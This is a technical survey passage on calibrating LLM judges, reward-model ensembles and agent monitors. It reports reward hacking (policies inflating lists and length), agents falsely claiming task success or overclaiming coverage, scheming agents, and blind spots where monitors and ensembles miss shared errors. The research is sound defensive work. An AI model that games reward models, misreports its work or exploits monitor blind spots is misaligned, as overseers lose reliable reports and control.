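Test sets often leave out the pairs that would expose these problems. Wang, Zhang and Choi calculated accuracy on MT-Bench using only the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs on which the human raters were unanimous. This makes the labels more reliable, but operators should expect a judge to be less accurate on ordinary traffic than on such a set. User preference data includes disputed cases, but each label is normally one person's choice, so nobody can tell whether a judge's "error" is a mistake or a minority opinion.

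When a vote splits because the judge overlooked a factual error, one careful reviewer can correct the verdict, but when it splits because people are divided, that reviewer only adds another opinion. An operator could find out which cause is more common by collecting several human ratings for a sample of split votes. Where people are divided too, the operator can treat the vote share as an estimate of opinion rather than a fault.

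For safety decisions, the majority's opinion may be the wrong target, because an operator might want to block a reply that one reader in five considers dangerous even if its average score is good. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested a cautious score that subtracts a penalty for the part of the distribution below the mean. It lowers reply A from 7.3 to 6.8 and reply B from 6.6 to 6.0. On RewardBench, the penalty raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy only from 79.3% to 79.9%, but that test measures agreement with one preferred answer, so it doesn't show whether the penalty protects a minority of readers. The penalty can protect them only if the judge's low scores reflect what real readers object to, and the weak correlations with human disagreement are little evidence that they do.

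## Reward models and ensembles trained on resampled data

Most reward models output a single number, called the reward, rather than a written verdict like a judge's. To build one, a developer replaces a language model's last layer with one that outputs this number, then trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person has marked the better answer. A chatbot then learns to write answers that earn high rewards, so a mistake in the reward model can affect many of the chatbot's answers.

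### From a score difference to a probability

Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

This is the formula for a guard's token probability, with the score difference in place of the logit difference. If two replies about the locked car score 2 and 1, the probability that the first is better is 0.73. Training raises the probability of the choices people made, so it minimizes the same kind of cross-entropy loss as training a guard on labels.

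A single score has no such meaning, because adding 10 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. An operator therefore can't tell from a reward of 2 alone whether a response is good or bad, or compare it with a reward of 2 for another prompt.

The score differences from a single reward model can be well calibrated. *WildReward* (2026) fits a two-parameter logistic curve to these differences on half of a benchmark and reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.8% on the other half. This is an easy test because both halves come from the same benchmark. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a 32-billion-parameter model to assign probabilities to levels of quality. Training reduced the model's ECE on RewardBench from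 26.7% to 5.2% and raised its accuracy from 70% to 91%.

### Several models instead of several runs

An ordinary reward model is deterministic, so scoring the same response twice gives the same number. Adding randomness earlier may not help much. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025), tests a reward model that writes a critique before giving a score. Sampling eight critiques raised its average accuracy across several benchmarks only from 68.5% to 68.8%, because the score hardly changed even when the critique changed a lot.

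Disagreement therefore has to come from several trained models, and developers have three main ways to make them differ.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used a variant of the bootstrap to vary the training data across an ensemble of reward models. For each model and each comparison, a coin flip decided whether the comparison counted twice or not at all, so each model learned from about half of the data. They also gave each model a different random final layer.

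The second is to keep the data and change only the random seed for fine-tuning. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five models this way. The seed set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. They trained each model on all the data because models trained on less of it did worse.

The third approach is to repeat the pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members share a pretraining run with ensembles whose members don't.

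Because the Bradley-Terry model leaves a constant free, scores from different reward models can't be compared directly. Suppose one reward model scores two replies 3 and 2, and another scores them −1 and −2. Both give the first reply a 0.73 chance of being better, yet their scores for each reply differ by 4 points, and the second model's score is always lower. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

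### Turning disagreement into a penalty

Coste and colleagues compare three ways to combine the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of an ensemble:

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = \bar{R} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i-\bar{R})^2$$

The scores from an ensemble of reward models can be combined in three ways. The mean score does not reflect disagreement between the models. The minimum score avoids overrating an answer as long as at least one model does not overrate it. The third rule subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance of the scores from their mean.

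In this made-up example, five reward models score three replies to the question about the locked car.

| Reply | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 1, 2, 9 | 3.0 | 2 | 1 | 2.08 |
| B | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.48 |
| C | 5, 4, 5, 4, −3 | 3.0 | 4 | −3 | 2.08 |

A has a higher mean than B because one model gave it a 9, but B ranks higher under the penalty and the minimum. The penalty also ranks B above C, even though four of the five models scored C higher. A and C have the same variance, 9.2, because variance does not depend on whether the odd score is high or low. Whether rejecting C is right depends on whether the dissenting model made a mistake or detected a problem the others missed.

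In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive all three rules from one expression:

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \ln \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-R_i/\beta}\Big)$$

This expression approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the minimum as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. Keeping the first two terms of its series expansion gives the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. A penalty of 0.1 corresponds to $\beta = 5$, for which the full expression gives 2.32 for A, 2.48 for B and 1.85 for C. Unlike the variance penalty, the full expression penalizes a single very low score more than a single very high one, which suits a developer who wants to avoid harm.

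### How training creates its own distribution shift

A reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, but is then used to change the answers it will score. The simplest way to use it is best-of-$n$ sampling, where a language model writes $n$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. The alternative is to train the language model, called the policy, by reinforcement learning on the reward.

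Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both select for the reward model's errors as well as for quality. If all of a model's answers are equally good and the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the reward of the best of 16 answers is too high by 1.8 points on average, and that of the best of 100 by 2.5 points. In reinforcement learning, the policy can also move to kinds of answers that the training comparisons never covered. Overoptimization occurs when the reward keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls.

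Developers usually limit the shift with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The distance is called the KL divergence. For best-of-$n$ sampling, it is at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 3.2 for $n = 64$ and 8.4 for $n = 12{,}500$. A strong KL penalty also blocks real improvements, since it depends only on how far the policy has moved and not on whether the reward model is reliable there. An ensemble might do better if its members disagree mostly where they are wrong.

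### Does disagreement predict error?

Gleave and Irving tested this in 2022 on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Their main reward model had 417 million parameters. Its probabilities were well calibrated overall, and calibration improved with more parameters and more data. They also tested the models on summaries of news articles, which the models had not been trained on.

Disagreement was much less useful. It was first tested in active learning, where a system chooses which comparisons people should label. Neither choosing the 4,096 comparisons with the most disagreement, 16 candidates at a time, nor choosing those with a probability closest to 0.5 worked better than choosing at random.

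To find out why, they replaced the human labels with labels drawn from a reward model trained on the full dataset. This gave every pair a known correct probability, so they could measure each ensemble's error directly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Redrawing the data raised the correlation slightly, but the difference could be due to chance.

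The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. When people are evenly split between two summaries, a probability of 0.5 is correct and the ensemble members should agree on it. Disagreement between members is meant to show what the models have not learned. Gleave and Irving suspected that their members were too similar to show this because they all started from the same pretrained model.

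### Ensembles against overoptimization

Coste and colleagues got much better results in 2023, in an experiment that used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment. This model labelled the training comparisons for smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and later measured the true quality of the answers. In one version of the experiment, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate the rate at which people disagree.

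The best-of-$n$ experiments sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Five reward models were combined in three ways, by taking the mean, taking the minimum, or penalizing variance. All three beat the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy (flipped) ones. Of the three, only the mean showed overoptimization, and only with noisy labels.

Overoptimization was harder to eliminate in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality. With noisy labels, training the policy on the ensemble's mean reward increased disagreement among the members to about 2.5 times its starting level. Training with the variance penalty increased it by only about 20%, so the penalty did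 keep the policy away from answers on which the ensemble members disagreed. An ensemble of four or five members was enough.

The flipped labels may have made the problem easier than it is in practice, because they were flipped at random. Human raters consistently prefer some kinds of answer, such as long or confident ones, and every member of an ensemble can learn those preferences.

### Errors that every member shares

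Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. They used human preferences for two of their three tasks. On data like the training data, their reward models were almost as accurate as one another. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 models at the largest size (3 billion parameters) had a mean accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

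The models' scores diverged once one of the models selected the summaries. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run scored the chosen summaries 2.63 on average, and models from other runs scored them 2.35, which is only 76% of the apparent improvement. Two models from different pretraining runs chose the same summary 26% of the time, compared with 43% for models that shared a run.

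The next table shows how often the summary chosen by an ensemble of five reward models beat one from the starting model, as scored by a larger reward model. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time.

| Way of combining scores | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
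| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

How the ensemble members differed mattered more than how they were combined, and the plain mean was the best way to combine them. Differences in pretraining runs mattered even more in reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models (220 million parameters). These are the larger model's scores for a chatbot trained to be helpful, with the mean as the combined reward.

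| Weight of the KL penalty | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

As the KL penalty weakened, quality collapsed first for the single model and then for the ensemble with a shared pretraining run. The ensemble with separate pretraining runs eventually lost quality too, but much less.

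Some errors survived even in that ensemble. Lists rose to about 50% of the chatbot's answers, although they made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. All the members rewarded these changes, so the changes caused no disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same way.

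*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, by Afrin and Shihab (2026), shows why this is hard to detect. Suppose that $J$ reward models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. If the scores are on a common scale, the variance of the averaged score's error and the expected disagreement are

$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big), \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

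The error variance that remains in the ensemble's average and the variance that shows up as disagreement among its members always add up to $\sigma^2$. With five models and $\rho = 0$, 20% of the variance remains and 80% shows up as disagreement. With $\rho = 0.9$, 92% remains and only 8% shows up, so the ensemble looks most certain when averaging has removed the least error. Adding members cannot reduce the remaining share below $\rho$.

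Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal an error shared by all ensemble members. If every member adds 2 points to answers with lists, the scores are identical to those of a perfect ensemble in a world where lists deserve those 2 points. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as new human ratings or answers that a program can check.

The outside evidence used to measure errors can make the members' shared error look larger or smaller than it is. If a developer measures errors against one stronger judge, that judge's random mistakes appear in every member's error and look like a shared fault. Afrin and Shihab remove this effect by using two reference scores with independent errors and calculating the covariance between the two sets of measured errors. A reference trained on the same data as the members can hide shared errors because it makes the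 same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues saw more overoptimization when their reference was PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the training comparisons, than when it was a reward model trained on them.

Combining different evaluators does not remove the limit either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models evaluated a model's solutions to maths problems, and their combined judgment served as the reward. This reward was smoother than one from a single evaluator, but in both cases the reward kept rising after long training while accuracy on GSM8K fell.

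### Reward models that write before they score

A reward model that generates text can use both signals with a single set of weights. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" about solutions to maths and word-manipulation problems. The reward is the token probability of "Yes". In a second version, the model first writes a step-by-step check of the solution, and the reward is the average probability of "Yes" over 32 sampled checks.

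The direct version did about as well as an ordinary verifier that outputs a number, or slightly better, and the version with chains did clearly better. In one example, a solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and concludes that a songwriter spent 12% of her time editing. The ordinary verifier gave it a 0.84 chance of being correct, while the average over 32 chains was 0.2498. For another solution, which contained an algebra slip, the scores were 0.827 and 0.438.

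Those two averages are almost exactly 8/32 and 14/32, so each chain probably ended with a probability close to 0 or 1, as with reasoning guards. In that case, 14 of the 32 chains missed the algebra slip, so a single chain can be unreliable.

The verifier with chains had a larger advantage over an ordinary verifier on problems further from the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained both verifiers on grade-school maths only and used them to pick the best of 32 solutions to other problems. The verifier with chains picked a correct solution 91.1% of the time on elementary maths, compared with 90.6% for the ordinary verifier, and 53.5% of the time on abstract algebra, compared with 50%. On competition problems, it needed about 5 solutions to match the ordinary verifier's result with 32. At 32 chains per solution, however, that takes 160 written chains instead of 32 short passes. The tests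 did not measure how well calibrated the verifiers' scores were.

DeepSeek's generalist reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, extends voting to questions without a checkable answer. For each prompt, the 27-billion-parameter model writes a list of principles, critiques the answers against them, and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The system samples this process several times and adds up the scores. Eight runs can produce totals from 8 to 80, which makes ties rarer than with a single run. A second reward model can filter the votes by estimating which critiques are sound and keeping the half it rates highest. The table shows average accuracy over several benchmarks.

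| Method | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, plain votes | 67.0% | 67.6% | – |
| Ordinary judge, votes weighted by token probability | – | 68.1% | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM, summed scores | 67.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, filtered votes | – | 72.0% | 72.8% |

For the ordinary judge, adding token probabilities to the votes helped about as much as the voting itself. A single DeepSeek-GRM run that always chose the most probable token reached 69.9%. Eight votes added only 0.7 points to that and 32 votes added 1.1, so the gain for DeepSeek-GRM is smaller than it looks. The filter helped more than the extra votes did.

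An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained from the same base model scored 68.6% in one pass. On the benchmark with verifiable answers, it scored 66.7%, compared with 60.4% for 32 votes and 63.2% for 32 filtered votes. A developer who mostly needs to judge maths or code would therefore have got worse results from generating 32 critiques than from using the Bradley-Terry model once.

### Recent comparisons of calibration and cost

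*RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compares four ways to attach an uncertainty to a reward. Two are ensembles, one with several small output networks, or heads, on a frozen language model and one with several LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights throughout the model. The third randomly switches off parts of the last layer. The fourth, a Bayesian linear head, uses a single output layer and calculates the uncertainty as

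$$u = \sqrt{z^{\top} H^{-1} z}$$

where $z$ is the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer, and $H$ summarizes the representations in the training comparisons. The uncertainty is large when $z$ points in a direction that was rare in training.

*RewardUQ* trained the four methods on about 62,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. All four had an ECE below 0.1 in the two base models examined for calibration. The ensembles were not clearly better calibrated than the Bayesian head, whose preference probability is in effect that of a single model because its reward comes from one ordinary linear layer. The researchers also scored how well each method's stated ranges separated right choices from wrong ones. The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on one of the three training sets. Starting from a model already trained as a reward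 model often mattered more than the choice of method. *RewardUQ* did not test any of the methods in reinforcement learning.

The costs differ far more than these results do.

| Source of the confidence signal | Extra training | Work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference of one reward model | none | one pass |
| Bayesian linear head | none, but one matrix to calculate | one pass |
| Ten linear heads on one 2-billion-parameter model | about 18,000 extra weights | one pass |
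| Five LoRA adapters | five small sets of weights | about five passes |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | four more fine-tuning runs | five passes |
| Five pretraining runs | four more pretraining and fine-tuning runs | five passes |
| Generative verifier with 32 chains | fine-tuning on written chains | 32 written chains |

The ten heads come from *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), which found that they gave different rewards to the same RewardBench answers despite identical training. This kind of ensemble takes the least compute because the heads share everything except the last layer, but for the same reason they probably share even more errors than separately fine-tuned models do.

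During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores every answer the policy writes, so extra computation per answer adds up. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) therefore estimate uncertainty from one model instead of an ensemble. The second paper uses conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set the width of a predicted range so that the range contains the true value a chosen share of the time. That guarantee normally requires new data to resemble the held-out data, but the policy's answers resemble it less as training continues.

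No published study seems to compare an ensemble's disagreement with a single model's probability while reinforcement learning is shifting the answers. The closest evidence on shift comes from image classifiers. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that ensembles were better calibrated than their individual members on shifted data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested models for satellite images, found that for one model, using an ensemble lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.026 under moderate image corruption but raised it by 0.027 under the most severe. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images did not help under shift and left one model's ECE at 0.40.

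A policy can change a lot during training, so reward models that are well calibrated at the start may not stay calibrated on later answers. A developer can check by periodically asking people to compare a sample of the policy's current answers and recalculating the ECE on those pairs. These comparisons would also expose a shared bias toward lists or long summaries, which agreement among the reward models cannot reveal.

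## Monitors that watch agents at work

A reward model usually scores finished answers, whereas a monitor often has to score an agent's actions while the agent is still working. When both the agent and the monitor are language models, there are two sets of token probabilities. Suppose an agent writes a command to delete a folder on a server, and the monitor answers "unsafe". The monitor's token probability is the probability it gave to "unsafe". The agent's token probabilities only measure how predictable each token of the command was to the agent, so they could all be 0.99 for a harmful command that follows naturally from a bad plan.

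Resampling can mean running the agent again, which produces a new record with different actions, or running the monitor again, which produces a new verdict on the same record.

### The agent's own token probabilities

An agent computes its token probabilities anyway, so a monitor that uses only these takes almost no extra compute. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested how much worse such a monitor is at detection than one that uses more compute. Mistral-7B-Instruct attempted problems from the MATH dataset step by step and got 26% right, and the monitor had to detect the wrong solutions. The monitor received a signal after each step and raised an alarm the first time the signal fell below a fixed threshold.

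One signal came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model that estimates whether each step is correct. The other was the lowest log-probability Mistral gave any token in the step. The team set a threshold for each signal to keep the false alarm rate on correct solutions within a target. With the target near 30%, the reward model flagged more than 90% of wrong solutions and the log-probability flagged about 50%. Random alarms would flag 30%. Out of 1,000 problems, Mistral would get about 740 wrong. The reward model would miss fewer than 74 of those, and the log-probability would miss about 370.

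The step scorer needs a second forward pass at every step. It is about as large as Mistral, so it roughly doubles the computation, although reading a finished step takes less time than writing one. Part of the benefit is that the scorer, unlike the log-probability, was trained specifically to find mathematical errors.

The log-probability signal may also partly measure solution length. An alarm sounds if any token's log-probability falls below the threshold, and a longer solution has more tokens that could trigger it. Mallappa found a similar effect in DeepConf's lowest-average score, but Schirmer and colleagues did not test for it.

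### False claims of success

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The main agent, built on qwen3.7-plus, failed 71 of 361 tasks and reported success on 64 of those 71. A smaller open-weight agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, reported finishing 214 tasks, and 118 of those reports were false.

The team ran UI-TARS on its own machines, so it had all the token log-probabilities. The best summary of them scored 0.687 at telling false claims from true ones, apparently measured as AUROC, the paper's usual measure. Several signals based only on behaviour did better. The published values for these signals come from a related task, predicting whether UI-TARS would fail: 0.818 for the number of tokens it wrote, 0.808 for the number of steps, and 0.765 for how often it returned to an earlier state. On the main agent,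 log-probability added nothing beyond length.

CURA is a monitor that combines such signals, including phrases like "not working" in the agent's reasoning and unexpected changes on the screen. Judged on complete runs of the main agent, it had an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.802 for the token count alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Its advantage was clearer when it had to raise an alarm during the run. At each step $t$, CURA adds up its standardized signals to get a score $S_t$ and updates a running total:

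$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when the total $W_t$ reaches a threshold, which is about 17 for a 10% limit on false alarms. A run that scores 2.5 at every step adds 2 to the total each time and triggers the alarm at the ninth step, whereas a single odd step rarely triggers it. The table shows the share of failures each method caught.

| Limit on false alarms per run | CURA | Token count | Step count |
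|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 41% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 56% | 38% | 47% |

CURA was tested on held-out runs, while the other two were tested on the same runs used to set their thresholds, so CURA's lead at 10% and 20% is probably understated. CURA makes no language model calls and needs only one pass of a small image encoder per screenshot.

The monitor mostly detects long, repetitive failures. At the 10% limit, it caught 61% of failures on tasks that involve several applications but none of the five failures on media-player and document tasks. In one document task, the agent correctly carried out a plan based on wrong assumptions about style, and nothing in its behaviour looked unusual. The agent's token probabilities might not reveal such a failure either, because an agent can assign high probability to every word of a mistaken plan.

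### One number or a whole distribution

A monitor's token probabilities can be a strong signal if its training fits the task. Schirmer and colleagues used the probability of "safe" from a classifier trained to detect harm token by token, and the classifier caught nearly all harmful outputs on data similar to its training data. Llama Guard, when judged by its probability of "safe", caught fewer than 80% of successful attacks in conversations with people trying to elicit harmful replies.

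A monitor that gives a score instead of a label has a distribution over the possible scores, as a judge does. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses such distributions to check its own test data. The benchmark contains 1,000 action sequences, and a monitor must predict from the early steps whether an agent will go on to do something unethical. The early steps should therefore look harmless individually. To check this, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate each step from 0 (completely ethical) to 5 (extremely unethical) and read the token probability of each digit. They rescaled the probabilities of the digits that the interface returned to sum to 1, then calculated an expected score between 0 and 1:

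$$s = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=0}^{5} k\,P(k)$$

Here $P(k)$ is the rescaled probability of digit $k$, so $s$ is the mean score used with judges, divided by 5. For example, if the probabilities are 0.6 for a 0, 0.3 for a 1 and 0.1 for a 3, $s$ is 0.12, although GPT-4o would most likely write "0".

*PreAct-Bench* scores the monitors it tests only on their verdict, ethical or unethical. It uses resampling in a separate test of how well models judge likelihood. Each model predicts the agent's next step ten times and labels each prediction malicious or benign. If $m$ of the ten are malicious, the rating is $5m/10$ rounded up, so even one malicious prediction gives a rating of 1. The table compares these ratings, and ratings that the models wrote directly, with those of human annotators. It uses the ranked probability score, which compares cumulative distributions, and a lower score is better.

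| Model | Ten samples | Written rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | 0.679 | 0.555 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 0.357 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3 30B, no reasoning | 0.425 | 0.179 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 0.251 | 0.181 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.744 | 0.421 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.329 | 0.179 |

The written rating was closer to the human ratings for every model, although a footnote in the paper draws the opposite conclusion. The sampled ratings were probably further off because most models' ten predictions nearly all agreed, which pushed those ratings to 0 or 5, while the human ratings were spread fairly evenly. Reasoning brought the sampled ratings closer to the human ones but made yes-or-no predictions worse, lowering Qwen3 30B's average F1 from 0.796 to 0.588.

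*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also found that a written score worked better than votes. The paper tests monitors that look for agents secretly pursuing a harmful goal. It measures the area under the ROC curve only up to a false-positive rate of 20%, rescaled so that chance is 0.1 and a perfect monitor gets 1. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the monitor, the result was 0.269 for one yes-or-no answer, 0.495 for the average of five such answers, which took five times the computation, and 0.905 for a single written score from 1 to 10.

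Yes-or-no votes again allow few thresholds. The comparison omits the token probability of "yes", which might have given a finer-grained score from one call.

### Repeating the monitor's call

Other studies have run a monitor several times on the same record. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, did so with 400 records from a simulated customer-support desk. A script handled each case correctly, and a program then added one fault to 300 of the records, so every label was known exactly. The monitor, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, checked each step.

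| Method | Faults caught | False alarms | ECE | Seconds per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, stated confidence | 85.7% | 0% | 0.033 | 10.4 |
| Majority of three runs, vote share | 84.3% | 1% | 0.084 | 30.2 |

Voting took three runs per record instead of one, without a measurable gain. The three runs agreed on 357 records and split on 43, so the majority answer's average vote share was 96.4%. The majority was right on 88% of the records, and this 8.4-point difference accounts for the whole expected calibration error (ECE). The Brier scores of the two methods did not differ measurably.

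One type of fault was an invented promise at the end of the agent's reply, such as a cancelled subscription that appears nowhere else in the record. The majority vote of the judge's three runs missed 42 of these 50 faults, and in 32 of the 42, none of the runs had flagged the record. Flagging a record whenever at least one run flagged it would have caught 36% of these faults instead of 16%, with false alarms at 2%.

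Stronger judges can be very consistent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to decide whether agents that had skipped some files admitted it, didn't mention it or claimed full coverage. The judge read each of 774 records eight times, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. The eight-run figures were also within a percentage point of the original ones, so one run is enough to estimate how common each behaviour is.

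Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), judges had to name the step where an agent went wrong, or answer that there was no mistake. One GPT-6 judge gave the same answer in all three passes on 15 of 20 records and another did so on 19, compared with 6 for GPT-5.5 and 5 for o3. But the GPT-6 judges reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. Of two human annotators, one found no mistakes in those runs and the other found one. Some of the judges' reports may be correct, because an agent can recover from a mistake and still succeed.

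Repeating an identical prompt also misses errors that depend on how the operator words the safety policy. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran four safety judges three times on each agent record at a temperature of 0 to measure ordinary variation. They then reworded the policy, and three annotators confirmed that the new wordings kept its meaning. The rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the ordinary variation. For three of the four judges, the most disruptive change was moving the policy's exceptions into a separate section at the start. Meaning-preserving rewordings on clear cases accounted for between 18% and 43% of all changed verdicts, so the changes were not limited to records on which people might disagree.

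### False alarms over many steps

A guard usually judges a prompt once, but a monitor may judge every step of a long run. If each harmless step has a probability $f$ of causing a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With $f$ at 1%, a harmless run of 50 steps has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep that chance at 1%, $f$ would have to be about 0.02%, or one harmless step in 5,000. The arithmetic is the same whether the monitor's score is a token probability or a vote share.

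Steps in a real run are not independent. An unusual but harmless task might trigger the monitor at every step, which would concentrate the false alarms in a few runs. With a 1% false alarm rate per step, the share of harmless runs with a false alarm could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, so an operator has to measure false alarms per run.

Schirmer and colleagues choose the threshold from complete runs for this reason. One of their methods takes $n$ safe runs and finds the most sensitive threshold for which

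$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the share of those runs with at least one alarm and $\epsilon$ is the limit. With 99 safe runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most four of them. With a limit of 1% it may flag none, and with fewer than 99 safe runs no threshold meets that limit. The method keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over possible sets of calibration runs, and a stricter version does so for nearly all sets.

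*E-valuator* (2025) uses a sequential test instead. After each step, it estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. To flag at most 10% of successful runs, it raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 10. The limit holds for runs of any length if the ratio is exact, but in practice the ratio is an estimate. When Schirmer and colleagues tested this version on Mistral's solutions, it exceeded limits of 5% and 10%. Their single threshold flagged wrong solutions earlier, about halfway through, and was otherwise competitive.

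These guarantees apply only to runs like those used to set the threshold. When Kumar and colleagues gave their agent a stronger planning model and left CURA's threshold unchanged, the false-alarm rate tripled. The operator would have to reset the threshold using the new agent's successful runs.

### When bad runs are rare

Developers often calibrate monitors on test sets in which half the cases are bad. Suppose a score of 0.9 is accurate on such a set, so that nine bad cases get this score for every harmless one. If only one case in a hundred is bad in use, there are 99 harmless cases for every bad one. The score then corresponds to 99 harmless cases for every nine bad ones, so the probability that a case is bad is 9/108, or about 8%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of bad cases in use, a score $p$ from balanced data becomes $p'$, where

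$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

This correction assumes that the proportion of bad cases changes but that bad and harmless cases each look the same as before. For $\pi = 0.01$, it subtracts about 4.6 from every logit difference, which leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. A score would have to be 0.9989 on balanced data to correspond to a 90% probability in use. The formula also applies to a calibrated vote share, but a share of ten votes can't take any value between 0.9 and 1.

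Precision, the share of alarms that are real, also falls when failures are rare. In an example from *PreAct-Bench*, 8 of 100 requests are malicious, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of the malicious requests and 90% of the harmless ones. It flags about seven malicious requests and nine harmless ones, so 44% of its alarms are real. The 8% comes from user requests to chatbots, and harmful behaviour by agents could be much rarer.

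Even a test with no false alarms can leave precision very uncertain. Mohammadi's single-run judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct records, but the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. Its precision could therefore be as low as 55% if 5% of records were faulty, or 19% if 1% were. Its ECE of 0.033 was measured on a set in which three-quarters of the records had a fault, so it would not apply to ordinary use.

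Long runs make the problem worse. If a service has 10,000 runs a day, each with 50 steps, and 100 of the runs are bad, a monitor that raises false alarms independently on 1% of steps would flag about 3,900 harmless runs. Even if it caught every bad run, only about 2.5% of the flagged runs would be bad. A monitor that raises false alarms on 1% of runs would flag 99 harmless runs, so if it also caught all 100 bad runs, about half of the flagged runs would be bad.
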